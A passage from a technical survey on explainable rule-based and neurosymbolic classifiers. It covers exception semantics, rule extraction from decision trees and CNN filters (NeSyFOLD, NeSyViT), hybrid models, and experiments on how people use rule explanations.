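Satisfying closure justifies reading a set of rules as defaults and exceptions, but that reading can also be correct when the rules violate closure. For example, suppose we keep "fever gives infection" and "rash gives allergy" and add M2. The first two rules still violate closure, but M2 is more specific than both and settles every case in which they conflict. The classifier and all three definitions then agree on every fully described patient.

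### A default that never decides a case

Exception closure alone allows another kind of failure. Consider these rules:

```
N1  infection :- fever.
N2  allergy   :- fever, rash.
N3  allergy   :- fever, no_rash.
```

They satisfy closure, because N2 and N3 are both more specific than N1. The classifier gives every patient with a fever the label "allergy". N1 never determines the label, since every patient with a fever either has a rash or doesn't.

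As a set of defaults, however, the rules fail. In round 0, N1 requires an infection in anyone with a fever, while N2 and N3 together rule it out. All three bodies are impossible, so we drop nothing and round 1 starts with the same three rules. Every later round is the same, so the bodies never get a finite rank. Haldimann and colleagues describe anything with an infinite rank as completely implausible. By Lehmann and Magidor's definition, any conclusion about a patient with a fever then follows, including both diagnoses.

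Madzime and Meyer solve this by pruning any rule whose cases are all covered by more specific rules with the opposite label. Such a rule can't affect a prediction, so removing it doesn't change the classifier's behavior. Without N1, the other two rules both have rank 0.

No amount of testing on patients would reveal this problem, because the classifier makes the same predictions with and without N1. But someone reading the printed rules would conclude from N1 that a fever normally indicates an infection, even though the classifier never makes that prediction.

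### Rules from every node of a decision tree

If we turn only the leaves of a decision tree into rules, no rule is an exception to another, because no case can reach two leaves. Madzime and Meyer make a rule from every leaf and also from every internal node whose majority label differs from its parent's. A node's majority label is the more common label among the training examples that reach it. The body of each rule consists of the tests on the path to its node.

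The following tree, with invented numbers, produces M1 to M3.

```
                          infection  allergy
all patients                    110      190
├─ no fever                      30      170   leaf
└─ fever                         80       20   M1
   ├─ no rash                    72        3   leaf
   └─ rash                        8       17   M2
      ├─ no stiff neck            2       17   leaf
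      └─ stiff neck               6        0   leaf, M3
```

Most of the 300 patients have an allergy, but most of those with a fever have an infection, so the fever node produces M1. The majority diagnosis changes again for patients who also have a rash, which produces M2, and once more for those with a stiff neck, which produces M3. The other three leaves each produce a rule, making six in all.

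Rules from a tree always satisfy closure. If two nodes are on the same path, the deeper node's rule contains all the tests in the other's rule and at least one more. If they are on different branches, their rules require different outcomes for the test where the paths split, so no case satisfies both bodies.

Each exception also marks a real change of majority in the training data, unlike FOLD-R++'s exception for unmarried people, which resulted from the order in which it learned its rules. But the change may rest on very few examples, as with M3, which comes from six patients.

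When every feature is known, each case reaches a leaf, and the leaf's rule is more specific than any other rule on its path, so the procedure always uses the leaf's rule. For example, a patient with a fever and no rash gets the label "infection" from the rule "fever and no rash", and the procedure discards M1. Rules from the inner nodes, such as M1, summarize the tree for a reader, but we could delete them all without changing any of these predictions.

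### Accuracy and rule counts on three data sets

Madzime and Meyer tested the method on three public data sets: 699 breast tumours, 8,124 mushrooms, and 45,211 records from a bank's marketing campaign. They repeated each test ten times, holding out a different tenth of the data each time. They set no limit on the depth of the trees built by CART, the standard tree learner. An exception pair consists of a rule and its exception.

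| Data set | Method | Accuracy | Rules | Exception pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Exception-closed rules | 0.946 | 13 | 8 |
| | CART | 0.957 | 34 | 0 |
| | RIPPER | 0.950 | 6 | 0 |
| Mushroom | Exception-closed rules | 0.999 | 14 | 8 |
| | CART | 1.000 | 17 | 0 |
| | RIPPER | 1.000 | 8 | 0 |
| Bank | Exception-closed rules | 0.897 | 38 | 6 |
| | CART | 0.867 | 6,017 | 0 |
| | RIPPER | 0.889 | 24 | 0 |

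The bank result looks the most impressive, with 38 rules predicting more accurately than 6,017. The limit that Madzime and Meyer put on the depth of their tree explains the difference better than the exceptions do. The exception-closed rules make exactly the same predictions as the tree they came from, so the comparison is between a small tree and a very large one, and a reader could ignore the exceptions and get the same accuracy from the small tree's leaves. Madzime (2026), in *Toward a Defeasible Semantics for Symbolic Classifiers*, a summary of thesis research, suggests instead that the hierarchy of exceptions may have prevented overfitting.

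Accuracy is also a poor guide on the bank data, where 88.3% of the records have the same label. A program that always predicted that label would be more accurate than the unrestricted tree. The reported accuracy and average recall imply that the 38 rules find about 19% of the records with the rarer label, while the unrestricted tree finds about 43%. The rules are right more often than the tree when they predict the rarer label, but a bank looking for the few customers who will accept an offer might still prefer the tree.

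The last column contains zeros because Madzime and Meyer took CART's rules only from the leaves. They could have extracted exceptions from the inner nodes in the same way. The experiment shows that ordinary trees can yield exception-closed rules without any change to the learning algorithm.

### Missing features and false rules

The proofs require every feature of the case to be known. If some are missing, the classifier uses the most specific rule whose whole body is satisfied by the recorded values. If a patient has a fever and nobody has recorded whether they have a rash, that rule is M1. This is when the inner nodes matter, but the guarantee doesn't cover such cases. Madzime considers the fallback natural, because there is no evidence that an exception applies, but notes that it doesn't in general match any of the three definitions.

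The classifier and rational closure can reach different conclusions from the six rules in the example tree. Suppose we know only that a patient has a rash. Every rule tests for fever, so none fires and the classifier abstains. Under rational closure, a fever with a rash is exceptional given these rules, so the patient is presumed to have no fever. The rules label patients without a fever "allergy", so rational closure concludes that the patient has an allergy.

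Even with complete records, the guarantee covers only what the rules mean. If we swapped "infection" and "allergy" in M1, M2 and M3, the new rules would still satisfy closure, with the same depths and ranks, and each prediction would still be a defeasible entailment under all three definitions. But every patient would get the opposite diagnosis. To find out which version is right, we would have to compare the rules with patients whose diagnoses we know.

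## Image and hybrid classifiers whose rules rest on a neural network

The rules about fevers and rashes take their facts from a record that somebody filled in. A photograph has no such record, so a system must turn its pixels into literals such as `bed(X)` before a logic program can classify it. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) uses a neural network to do this. It learns rules over the network's internal signals, names those signals, and uses s(CASP) to justify the label of a single image.

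### From filters to literals

NeSyFOLD starts with a convolutional neural network (CNN) trained to classify images. A CNN consists of layers of filters, also called kernels. Each filter is a small grid of numbers that the network slides across its input to produce a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responds at each position. The network's final layers normally combine the last set of feature maps into a label, but NeSyFOLD replaces these layers with a logic program. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), CNNs suit this purpose because single filters tend to detect local visual concepts.

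The logic program needs each filter to be either true or false for an image, so NeSyFOLD converts the feature maps in three steps:

1. Square all the values in the filter's feature map, add them up and take the square root. The result is the filter's norm for that image.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the filter's norms over the training images, and set its threshold at 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation.
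3. Call the filter active for an image if its norm exceeds the threshold, and inactive otherwise.

Suppose a filter's norms have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, so its threshold is 6 + 2.8 = 8.8. A photograph with a norm of 9 makes the literal true and one with 8.7 makes it false, though the filter responded almost identically to both. Both norms are below the mean, so the literal can be true without an unusually strong response. The norm also covers the whole feature map, so the literal doesn't record where in the picture the filter responded.

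These steps produce a table with a row for each training image and a column for each filter. FOLD-SE-M, a version of FOLD-SE for more than two labels, learns default rules from the table, much as FOLD-SE did from the census. Padalkar and colleagues give this example:

```
target(X,'2') :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X).
```

Image X belongs to class 2 if filter 3 is inactive, filter 54 is active and the exception doesn't apply.

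### How a filter comes to be called "bed"

The rule means little to a reader who doesn't know what filters 3 and 54 detect. In earlier work, people looked at the images that activated each filter most and chose a name. NeSyFOLD automates this using images in which annotators have marked which object every pixel belongs to:

1. Take the ten images with the highest norms for the filter.
2. In each image, keep only the region where the filter responded.
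3. Calculate what share of that region each kind of object covers.
4. Add up the shares over the ten images and rescale them.
5. Name the filter after the object with the highest score and any others within a set margin of it.

If a filter scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, and the margin is 0.1, its name is `cabinets1_door1`. The numbers in the name distinguish it from other filters named after the same objects. With names filled in, the example rule classifies an image as a bathroom if `bathtub` is active, `bed` is inactive and the exception doesn't apply.

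The name depends on the ten images with the strongest responses, but the literal is true for every image whose response is above the threshold. If the threshold is below the average response, more than half of all images could exceed it, and many of them may look nothing like those ten.

Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by hand. For test images that the program classified correctly, they judged whether a named object was visible in the region where each active filter in the fired rule responded. One visible object was enough, even if the name listed several. A wider margin improved the result because longer names are more likely to include a visible object. The check left out misclassified images, where a wrong name could matter most, and negated literals.

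Padalkar, Wang and Gupta report another test in the 2023 workshop version of *NeSyFOLD*. They trained a network on images of deserts, highways and lakes, then wrote a rule by hand that classifies an image as a beach if the filters named "sand" and "water" are both active. The rule recognized 690 of 1,000 beach photographs, although the network had no "beach" class. This is some evidence that the filters are aptly named. But the rule was tested only on beaches, so we don't know how many deserts and lakes it would also have classified as beaches.

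A network's outputs are easier to name when they could stand for only a few things than when they could stand for many, as with a photograph of a kitchen. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) learns rules about a three-by-three board in which each square contains a handwritten digit standing for X, O or a blank. After training, the researchers name each output of the network after whichever of the three it responds to.

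### A forest road, line by line

The workshop version prints a complete program for telling apart forest roads, driveways and desert roads. It is correct for 83% of test images. Here it is in shortened notation:

```
G1  forest_road :- trees2, not house4, not ab1.
G2  driveway    :- house5_building2.
G3  desert_road :- not trees1, not ab2.
G4  forest_road :- not house2, not trees2, trees3.
G5  driveway    :- not house5_building2, not road2.
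G6  forest_road :- not road2.
G7  ab1         :- not trees3, house3_building1.
G8  ab2         :- not ground1_road1, house1.
```

For one image, s(CASP) proves the label "forest road" as follows.

```
forest_road            YES   by G1
├─ trees2              YES   filter active
├─ not house4          YES   filter inactive
└─ not ab1             YES   ab1 fails
   └─ trees3           YES   filter active
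```

The first line under the label means that the norm of one filter exceeded its threshold. The tree can't show why, because the cause is in the network's earlier layers.

In English, the second line becomes "there is no evidence that 'house4' holds". The tree covers only one of the program's five filters with "house" in their names, so it doesn't establish that the picture contains no house, although a reader would naturally take it that way. The exception `ab1` involves another of these filters, `house3_building1`, but s(CASP) never evaluates it because `trees3` already makes the exception fail. Padalkar and colleagues also overstate the rule when they summarize it as "trees and no houses or buildings". If a photograph of a cottage among trees activated `trees2`, `trees3`, `house3_building1` and `house5_building2`, but not `house4`, G1 would fire and the program would label the photograph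 a forest road.

G2 would label the same photograph a driveway. To avoid giving two labels, the program uses the rules as a decision list, in which the first rule that fires determines the label. The rules don't contain this order, so if a user asks s(CASP) whether the cottage is a driveway, it can prove that too, with a valid one-line tree. A proof of a label therefore doesn't establish that the classifier returned it. The 2024 paper avoids this problem by leaving the label open in the query, so that s(CASP) tries the rules from the top and its first answer is the classifier's.

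The order also means that the classifier never reaches G6, which Padalkar and colleagues describe as a rule for unusual forest roads that the earlier rules missed. G6 requires `road2` to be inactive, and two earlier rules already cover every such image. G2 covers those in which `house5_building2` is active, and G5 covers the rest. The learner probably created G6 for forest roads that earlier rules had already mislabelled, much as FOLD-R++ created an exception for unmarried people who were no longer relevant. s(CASP) can still use G6 to prove "forest road" for an image that the classifier labels a driveway.

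### Replacing the final layers or imitating them

We can use such a program in two ways, and the tree explains something different in each.

In the first kind of hybrid, a logic program replaces the network's final layers. Its rules determine the label, and the proof tree shows the computation that produced the label, starting from the predicates. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, use a decision tree in the same position. Each node can test a combination of several features, so a condition on the path to a prediction may be harder to put into words than "filter 54 is active".

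In the second, the original network still makes the predictions and the program only imitates it. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) showed in *ERIC* that a logic program can approximate the behaviour of a CNN's filters, even across several layers. This could extend an explanation below the last layer, but the program lost more information as they chained the approximations together. *NEUROLOGIC* (2026) also extracts rules from trained networks and aims to handle larger architectures than earlier methods could.

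For an imitation, we need to know how often it gives the same label as the original. This is its fidelity:

fidelity = test images that get the same label from both ÷ all test images

Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares the program's labels with the true ones. A program that gave the same label as an inaccurate network in every case would have perfect fidelity and low accuracy.

The table shows results from the 2024 paper. Before extracting the rules, Padalkar and colleagues retrained the network with Elite BackProp, a method that concentrates each class in a few filters. Size is the total number of predicates in the rule bodies.

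| Images | Accuracy of the CNN | Accuracy of the rules | Fidelity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 99 |

Across all seven data sets, the average size was 36, compared with 120 without Elite BackProp and 211 for ERIC. The rules' average accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.72 for ERIC's.

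With ten kinds of room, the program and the network disagreed on about half the images. The program would be a poor classifier if it replaced the network, though its proof trees would correctly explain its own labels. If it were used to explain the network's predictions, about half its trees would be for a label the network did not give. With two kinds of room, this would happen for 7 images in 100.

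The network and the rules can give an image the same label for different reasons, and fidelity measures only whether the labels match. The original layers use the exact strength of every filter's response, while the rules use only whether each of a few filters is on or off. The network might therefore recognize a bedroom mainly by its curtains and lamps, while the program recognizes it mainly by its bed.

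*Bridging Deep Learning and Logic Programming for Explainability through ILP* (Dreossi, 2025) describes a plan to learn rules from weather data and use them to explain the forecasts of a separate, more accurate neural network. If the network is more accurate on the same cases, it must sometimes be right where the rules are wrong, and in those cases the rules support a different forecast from the one they are meant to explain.

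Some systems use logic only in training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes one such method, the semantic loss, which penalizes a network for outputs that violate given rules. The trained network then computes its predictions without using the rules. A proof from those rules could show that a prediction is consistent with them, but not how the network reached it.

### Better accuracy and shorter rules in 2025

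The accuracy gap in the 2024 results has since narrowed. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, attribute the gap to converting filter values to on or off only after training, when the network has learned to use their exact values. They instead choose a few filters for each class at the start. During training, a penalty pushes those filters towards 1 for images of the class and all other filters towards 0, so rounding the values afterwards changes little. Compared with NeSyFOLD using Elite BackProp, accuracy rose by 9% and the rule sets shrank by 53% on average. The rules came within 3% of the original CNN's accuracy.

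This training also changes what a literal means. The penalty pushes a bathroom filter to respond to every bathroom, including those without a bathtub. The naming procedure might still label the filter `bathtub` if bathtubs cover most of the region it responds to. A tree that gives the bathtub as the reason for the label "bathroom" could then show little more than that the network's bathroom filter was active.

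*Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) extends the approach to vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches and combine information across all of them, so no part of the network naturally detects one local pattern. The paper's system, NeSyViT, replaces the transformer's final layer with 128 neurons. It trains them so that images of the same class activate similar neurons, values are close to 0 or 1, and only a few neurons are active at a time. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules over the neurons.

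For ten kinds of room, Padalkar and Gupta report an accuracy of 94% with a rule-set size of only 14, compared with 76% for an ordinary transformer. Across all seven data sets, the average accuracy was 98%, compared with about 93% for the transformer. The rules may not be the reason for this improvement, because NeSyViT also trains the network towards different goals. To separate the two effects, one would have to compare the rules with an ordinary final layer on the same retrained network.

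Three rules are enough to classify bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens with 99% accuracy:

```
V1  bedroom  :- bed1.
V2  bathroom :- not water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1.
V3  kitchen  :- refrigerator2.
```

V2 applies only if V1 fails. The one-line justification for a bathroom is that a neuron named after four other objects is inactive, with no mention of a toilet, bath or sink. If a photograph of a forest activated neither that neuron nor `bed1`, the program would classify it as a bathroom and give the same justification.

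Two of the program's three neuron names are also unreliable. Padalkar and Gupta looked at the images that most strongly activate each neuron. The bed neuron consistently responds to beds, but the other two respond to a mixture of features. Changing every name would leave the program's accuracy at 99%, because the rules depend only on which neurons are active.

For 43 traffic signs, NeSyViT learned 43 rules with about 44 different predicates, roughly one for each sign. Rules this short are easy to read, but the network makes most of the distinctions between signs before the program starts.

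Padalkar and Gupta suggest viewing heatmaps of what each neuron responds to, which is practical when there are only three neurons. They also plan to use a multimodal language model to name the neurons. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead start with named symbols in *Concept-RuleNet*. A language model combines the symbols into rules, and a vision model estimates how far each symbol is present in a new image. This avoids having to guess what an unnamed neuron detects, though whether a literal is true still depends on a neural network's estimate. Sinha and colleagues report up to 50% fewer hallucinated symbols in the rules. Concept-RuleNet also runs the rules alongside black-box models, so a rule trace may account for only part of the prediction.

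### When the hybrid classifier uses its rules

Wielinga and Heyninck's hybrid also pairs rules with an opaque model, but only one determines each label. They apply it to five medical data sets from the UCI repository. FOLD-R++ produces the rules, which test recorded values such as age and blood pressure, so nobody has to name any neurons. The opaque model can be a neural network, a random forest (a group of decision trees that vote), a support vector machine (SVM), or a method that compares a patient with the most similar earlier patients.

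The opaque model gives a confidence with each prediction. If the confidence is above 0.6, the hybrid returns the model's label. Otherwise it returns the label from the rules. Wielinga and Heyninck chose this threshold in preliminary tests.

They tried four models on each data set. Of the 20 combinations, six became significantly more accurate and two significantly less so.

| Data set and model | Model alone | Hybrid | FOLD-R++ alone |
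|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, SVM | 72.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| *E. coli* proteins, SVM | 57.1% | 87.5% | 95.2% |
| Heart disease, SVM | 63.5% | 71.3% | 74.3% |
| *E. coli* proteins, neural network | 92.5% | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| Kidney disease, SVM | 91.4% | 93.1% | 62.0% |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 93.6% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Autism, random forest | 97.4% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Breast cancer, random forest | 96.4% | 95.5% | 94.4% |

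The largest gains came from correcting weak models. On the autism data, the SVM scored almost exactly as it would have by giving everyone the more common label. In three of the six improved combinations, the rules alone would have been more accurate than the hybrid. The kidney data provide better evidence for combining rules with a model, because the hybrid was more accurate than either alone. The rules sometimes overruled correct predictions by the random forests.

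The method based on similar patients never changed, probably because the software uses the votes of five neighbours by default. The winning label then has at least three votes, a confidence of at least 0.6, so the rules may never have taken effect.

The hybrid records a proof tree for every patient, but the tree explains the returned label only if the rules decided it. In one breast-cancer case, the rules predicted "benign", but the neural network correctly predicted "malignant" with a confidence of nearly 1, and the hybrid returned the network's label. The tree shows which conditions for a malignant tumour were not met, so a physician who read it as the explanation would find reasons for the opposite diagnosis. Wielinga and Heyninck acknowledge this limitation. The problem is harder to notice when the network and the rules agree, because the tree then appears to explain a label that the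 opaque network produced by its own computation.

A tree can be hard to match with the final label even when the rules decided that label. For one heart patient, Wielinga and Heyninck write that the SVM predicted heart disease and the rules corrected this to a negative prediction. But the tree they print shows why the label "absent" does not hold, which supports a prediction that the patient has the disease. FOLD-R++ learned its rules for "absent", so that was its positive label, whereas a physician would call a patient with the disease positive. Wielinga and Heyninck may have confused the two meanings of "positive" when describing the case.

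## Experiments with people who were shown rule explanations

If researchers can misread a tree from a hybrid classifier they built themselves, other readers probably can too. Experiments can show how much a rule explanation helps people, but the result depends on what the experimenter measures.

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested the three kinds of explanation from the work on MYCIN: a trace of the system's reasoning, a justification of its rules and an account of its strategy. Twenty practicing auditors in a laboratory evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that could give these explanations. The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

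The sample of twenty people was small, and the study measured acceptance, which is desirable only when the advice is right. Ye and Johnson expect the result to carry over to other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to check. In such fields, a persuasive explanation of a wrong conclusion could do a lot of damage. Southwick had warned in 1991 that an explanation may leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they need to refute it.

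### Liking, accepting, predicting and noticing errors

The bird program's proof that Olga the ostrich flies can illustrate four outcomes that people often confuse. An experimenter could show the proof to a reader and measure any of these:

- **Liking:** does the reader rate the proof as clear or useful?
- **Accepting:** does the reader agree that Olga flies?
- **Predicting:** can the reader work out what the program will conclude about another ostrich?
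- **Noticing errors:** does the reader object that ostriches can't fly?

A reader who understands the program perfectly will correctly predict that it classifies the next ostrich as a flier too, but must know about ostriches to see that this classification is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly distinguishes language model explanations that help people predict a model's behavior from those that help them judge whether an answer is correct.

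*Features of Explainability* (2022) reports an experiment in which 127 volunteers predicted the decisions of a simple AI system. Counterfactual explanations produced more satisfaction and trust than causal ones, but people predicted no more accurately with them.

### Using a rule that people could not find

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly, and they measured this in experiments. The title refers to a standard Donald Michie proposed in 1988, which requires a learning system to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the examples alone.

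The first experiment had 78 cognitive science students, all of whom had taken a course in Prolog. They read programs that defined family relations under meaningless names, like this one, shown here with different variables:

```
p(A,C)  :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

Here `p1` means "parent" and `p` means "grandparent". The students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether `p` holds for two particular people. Those who correctly named `p` scored 6.56 on average, compared with 5.04 for those who gave a wrong name. The gap was wider for a definition of "ancestor" that refers to itself, at 5.75 against 3.08. But asking students to name the relation before they answered didn't help, so good names and good answers may both result from understanding the program.

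Muggleton and colleagues also tested whether an intermediate predicate like `p1` makes a program easier to understand. It shortens the definition of "great-grandparent" the most, from eight rules to three. Even there, they found only weak evidence that it helped, and only when the other names were also meaningless and the students answered the questions before naming the relation. This result gives little reason to think that FOLD-R++'s invented predicates, such as `ab4`, make its proofs easier to follow.

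The second experiment tested Michie's standard on 43 students. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a rule about chemical reactions. One group first tried to find the rule from examples, and only one of its 22 members succeeded. The table shows the average scores out of 7, excluding that person.

| Group | Before seeing the learned rules | After seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| 21 who had looked for the rule | 1.76 | 5.24 |
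| 21 who had done an unrelated task | not tested | 4.33 |

Practice can't explain most of the improvement, because the second group had none and still scored 4.33. However, guessing on the five yes-or-no questions would have earned 2.5 points on average, so the very low first score may be partly due to people preferring not to guess.

The experiment shows that people can apply a rule they couldn't discover themselves, at least if they know some Prolog. The learned program was correct, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice an incorrect rule.

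Muggleton and colleagues also summarize two earlier comparisons relevant to presenting rules. Lim, Dey and Avrahami found in 2009 that people understood a system better when told why it had done something than when told why it had not. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec found in 2016 that people described classes three times as accurately from unordered rules as from a decision list.

### The mental cost of running rules

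Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that a correct rule can also make people perform worse. They began with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where explanations had no consistent effect on London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils or people recruited online. They suspected that the adults already knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

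They therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which players take turns to occupy nine territories. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. A learning program produced rules for positions that the first player can win in one, two or three moves. In words, they are:

1. To win in one move, make a move that completes a winning set of three.
2. To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two places in a winning set whose third place is empty.
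3. To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two.

Ninety people took part online. They chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone learned which moves were right, and one group also saw the rules explained in words and pictures. The main analysis covers 58 people with middling scores at the start, 29 in each group.

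| Positions winnable in | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| One move | No significant effect |
| Two moves | Better choices than without them (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Worse choices after seeing them (p = 0.005) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

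Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with two limits on what people can do in their heads. The first concerns learning the rules. If people pick up a program by searching through possible programs, longer ones are much harder to find. The number of possible programs with n rules is

mⁿ × k⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where m is the number of rule patterns, k the number of predicates, and j the largest number of literals in a body. For the Island Game, m is 4 and both k and j are 2, so the number is 32ⁿ. Four rules give about a million possibilities and seven give about 34 billion. Judging from how people described their strategies afterwards, Ai and colleagues put the limit at two rules for the online participants and four for a group of students. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven.

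The second limit concerns running the rules once you know them. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind at each step. A noughts-and-crosses board costs 10, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine squares. Making one move costs 34:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ask for a move from the current board | 12 |
| Hold the current board and the new one together | 21 |
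| Register that the move is possible | 1 |

The effort a strategy takes is the sum of the effort for each step. An explanation should help only if its strategy takes less effort than working out the position from the basic rules of the game. Counting pairs saves effort when the win is two moves away, because the player doesn't have to imagine every reply, but the explanation offers no shortcut when the win is one move away.

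The results fit this account but don't test it very strictly. The experiment covered only three kinds of position, and those with the longest rules were also the hardest to play. Ai and colleagues used the same experiment both to estimate the limit on learning and to support it. They found no significant effect among the students, in a comparison of only nine people, two of whom had no explanations.

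The account also suggests that reading a proof tree is easier than generalizing from it to other cases. The tree for person 30 shows the result of each sub-goal, so the reader doesn't have to run the rules. But to predict the label of an unmarried person with a large capital gain, the reader would have to evaluate `ab4` and its three exceptions.

One way to reduce the effort is to teach people a program in stages. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), explanations taught this way helped people rediscover merge sort, a method for sorting lists. Another way is to write better explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this with language models in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. Their participants had to choose the most informative first test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. A good test rules out about half of the possible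 faults whatever the result, and a learned logic program contained this strategy.

Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned only from feedback on their choices, 62 also read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short ones written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on the circuits or on two related tasks. Among the 56 people who did well on their first attempt, those who read the experts' explanations did better on the circuits than either of the other groups. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. Language models acting as judges had rated the generated explanations above the experts', but these ratings did not predict what people learned.

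### Grouping details and leaving them out

The closest test of a tool from the earlier sections used xclingo. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, asked whether people learn more from its explanations after simplification. They illustrate the two kinds of simplification with a program about flowers:

```
scent      :- spiky, needsWater, headLargerLeaf.
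needsWater :- habitatWater.
needsWater :- habitatMud.
```

Suppose every flower in the collection has spiky leaves. Removal drops `spiky`, because it doesn't distinguish any of these flowers from the others. Clustering merges the two wet habitats, because both lead to the same conclusion. The simplified program is:

```
scent      :- needsWater, headLargerLeaf.
needsWater :- habitatWaterOrMud.
```

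Participants learned three rules, one each about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each rule, they saw two positive examples with explanations in words, and then classified six new cases, half of them positive, without explanations. Four groups saw different versions of the explanations. The paper reports 99 participants, but the group sizes add up to 97.

| Explanation | People | Accuracy compared with the full version | Answer time compared with the full version |
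|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | | |
| Clustered | 19 | Higher (p = 0.009) | No significant difference |
| Details removed | 15 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both | 44 | Higher (p = 0.016) | Shorter (p = 0.018) |

Clustering therefore improved understanding, measured as the ability to predict the program's output. The evidence is modest, because strictly correcting for all pairwise comparisons among the four groups would raise even the lower of the two accuracy p-values to about 0.05.

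Saribatur and colleagues take shorter answer times as a sign of less mental effort. They attribute the faster answers to removal, because people who saw both removal and clustering were also faster than those who saw only clustering. But removal alone produced no significant gain in speed in a group of 15, so it may help only when combined with clustering.

The simplifications did not significantly change how confident people felt or how useful they found the explanations. Saribatur and colleagues would have missed both effects if they had only asked for ratings.

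Removing details also carries a risk that the experiment could not detect. A detail counts as irrelevant if the program can do without it for a chosen set of cases, which here were the cases in the experiment. In the flower example, someone who read the simplified explanation would expect a smooth-leaved flower with a large head to have a scent if it grew in water. That would be wrong, because the original program requires spiky leaves, but the set contains no such flower. Izza and colleagues' method for shortening decision-tree paths is safer in this respect, because the conditions it keeps guarantee the label for every possible case that meets them.

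Every group received explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the full explanation was better than no explanation. It also leaves out negation as failure, which xclingo doesn't explain. The cactus program states explicitly that a plant is not leaf-shaped, and the explanation gives the plant's actual shape as the reason. We therefore don't know how simplification affects people's understanding of a line like "there is no evidence that the patient is pregnant".

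Participants were right about 82% of the positive cases but 70% of the negative ones. They had seen no explained negative example, and there are many ways for a case to fail a rule with several conditions. Accurate predictions don't prove that someone understands the rule. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of explanations that highlight parts of the input, points out that people can predict well by learning to associate a highlighted shape with a label.

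### Wrong predictions and over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. To measure it, researchers have to include wrong predictions and analyze the responses to them separately, because readers who differ in over-reliance can have the same overall accuracy. Suppose two readers each see 100 labels from the thirteen-rule census program, 86 of them correct. The first accepts every label, including the 14 wrong ones, and is right 86 times. The second rejects six of the wrong labels and six of the correct ones, and is also right 86 times.

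In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications. Some had no help from AI, some saw only its advice, and others also saw an explanation based on examples, features, rules or counterfactuals. People followed the advice more often when the AI's stated confidence was high. Counterfactual explanations were harder to understand, but they improved the accuracy of decisions overall and increased reliance on the AI when it was right. Cau and Spano highlight no such benefit for rules.

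They also describe an earlier experiment, led by Cau, on AI advice about trading stocks. When the AI was confident but wrong, people over-relied on it more with explanations based on examples than with those based on rules or features. This is encouraging for rules, but it doesn't show whether rule explanations are better than no explanation.

Most other recent experiments use explanations written by language models, and their results are less encouraging:

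- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI predictions about census and student data. They relied on the AI more when it gave neutral or mildly persuasive explanations than when it gave only its prediction, but their decisions were no more accurate.
- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who were assessing claims found explanations more helpful than none, but over-relied on the AI to about the same extent.
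- *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people handled wrong predictions best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

Proof trees could do better because readers can check them line by line. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) provides some support for this. It tested links from a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis steps behind them. People rated incorrect claims as less accurate when they had these links than when they had the program code or no explanation. The code also contained the analysis, but the links probably made the steps easier to inspect.

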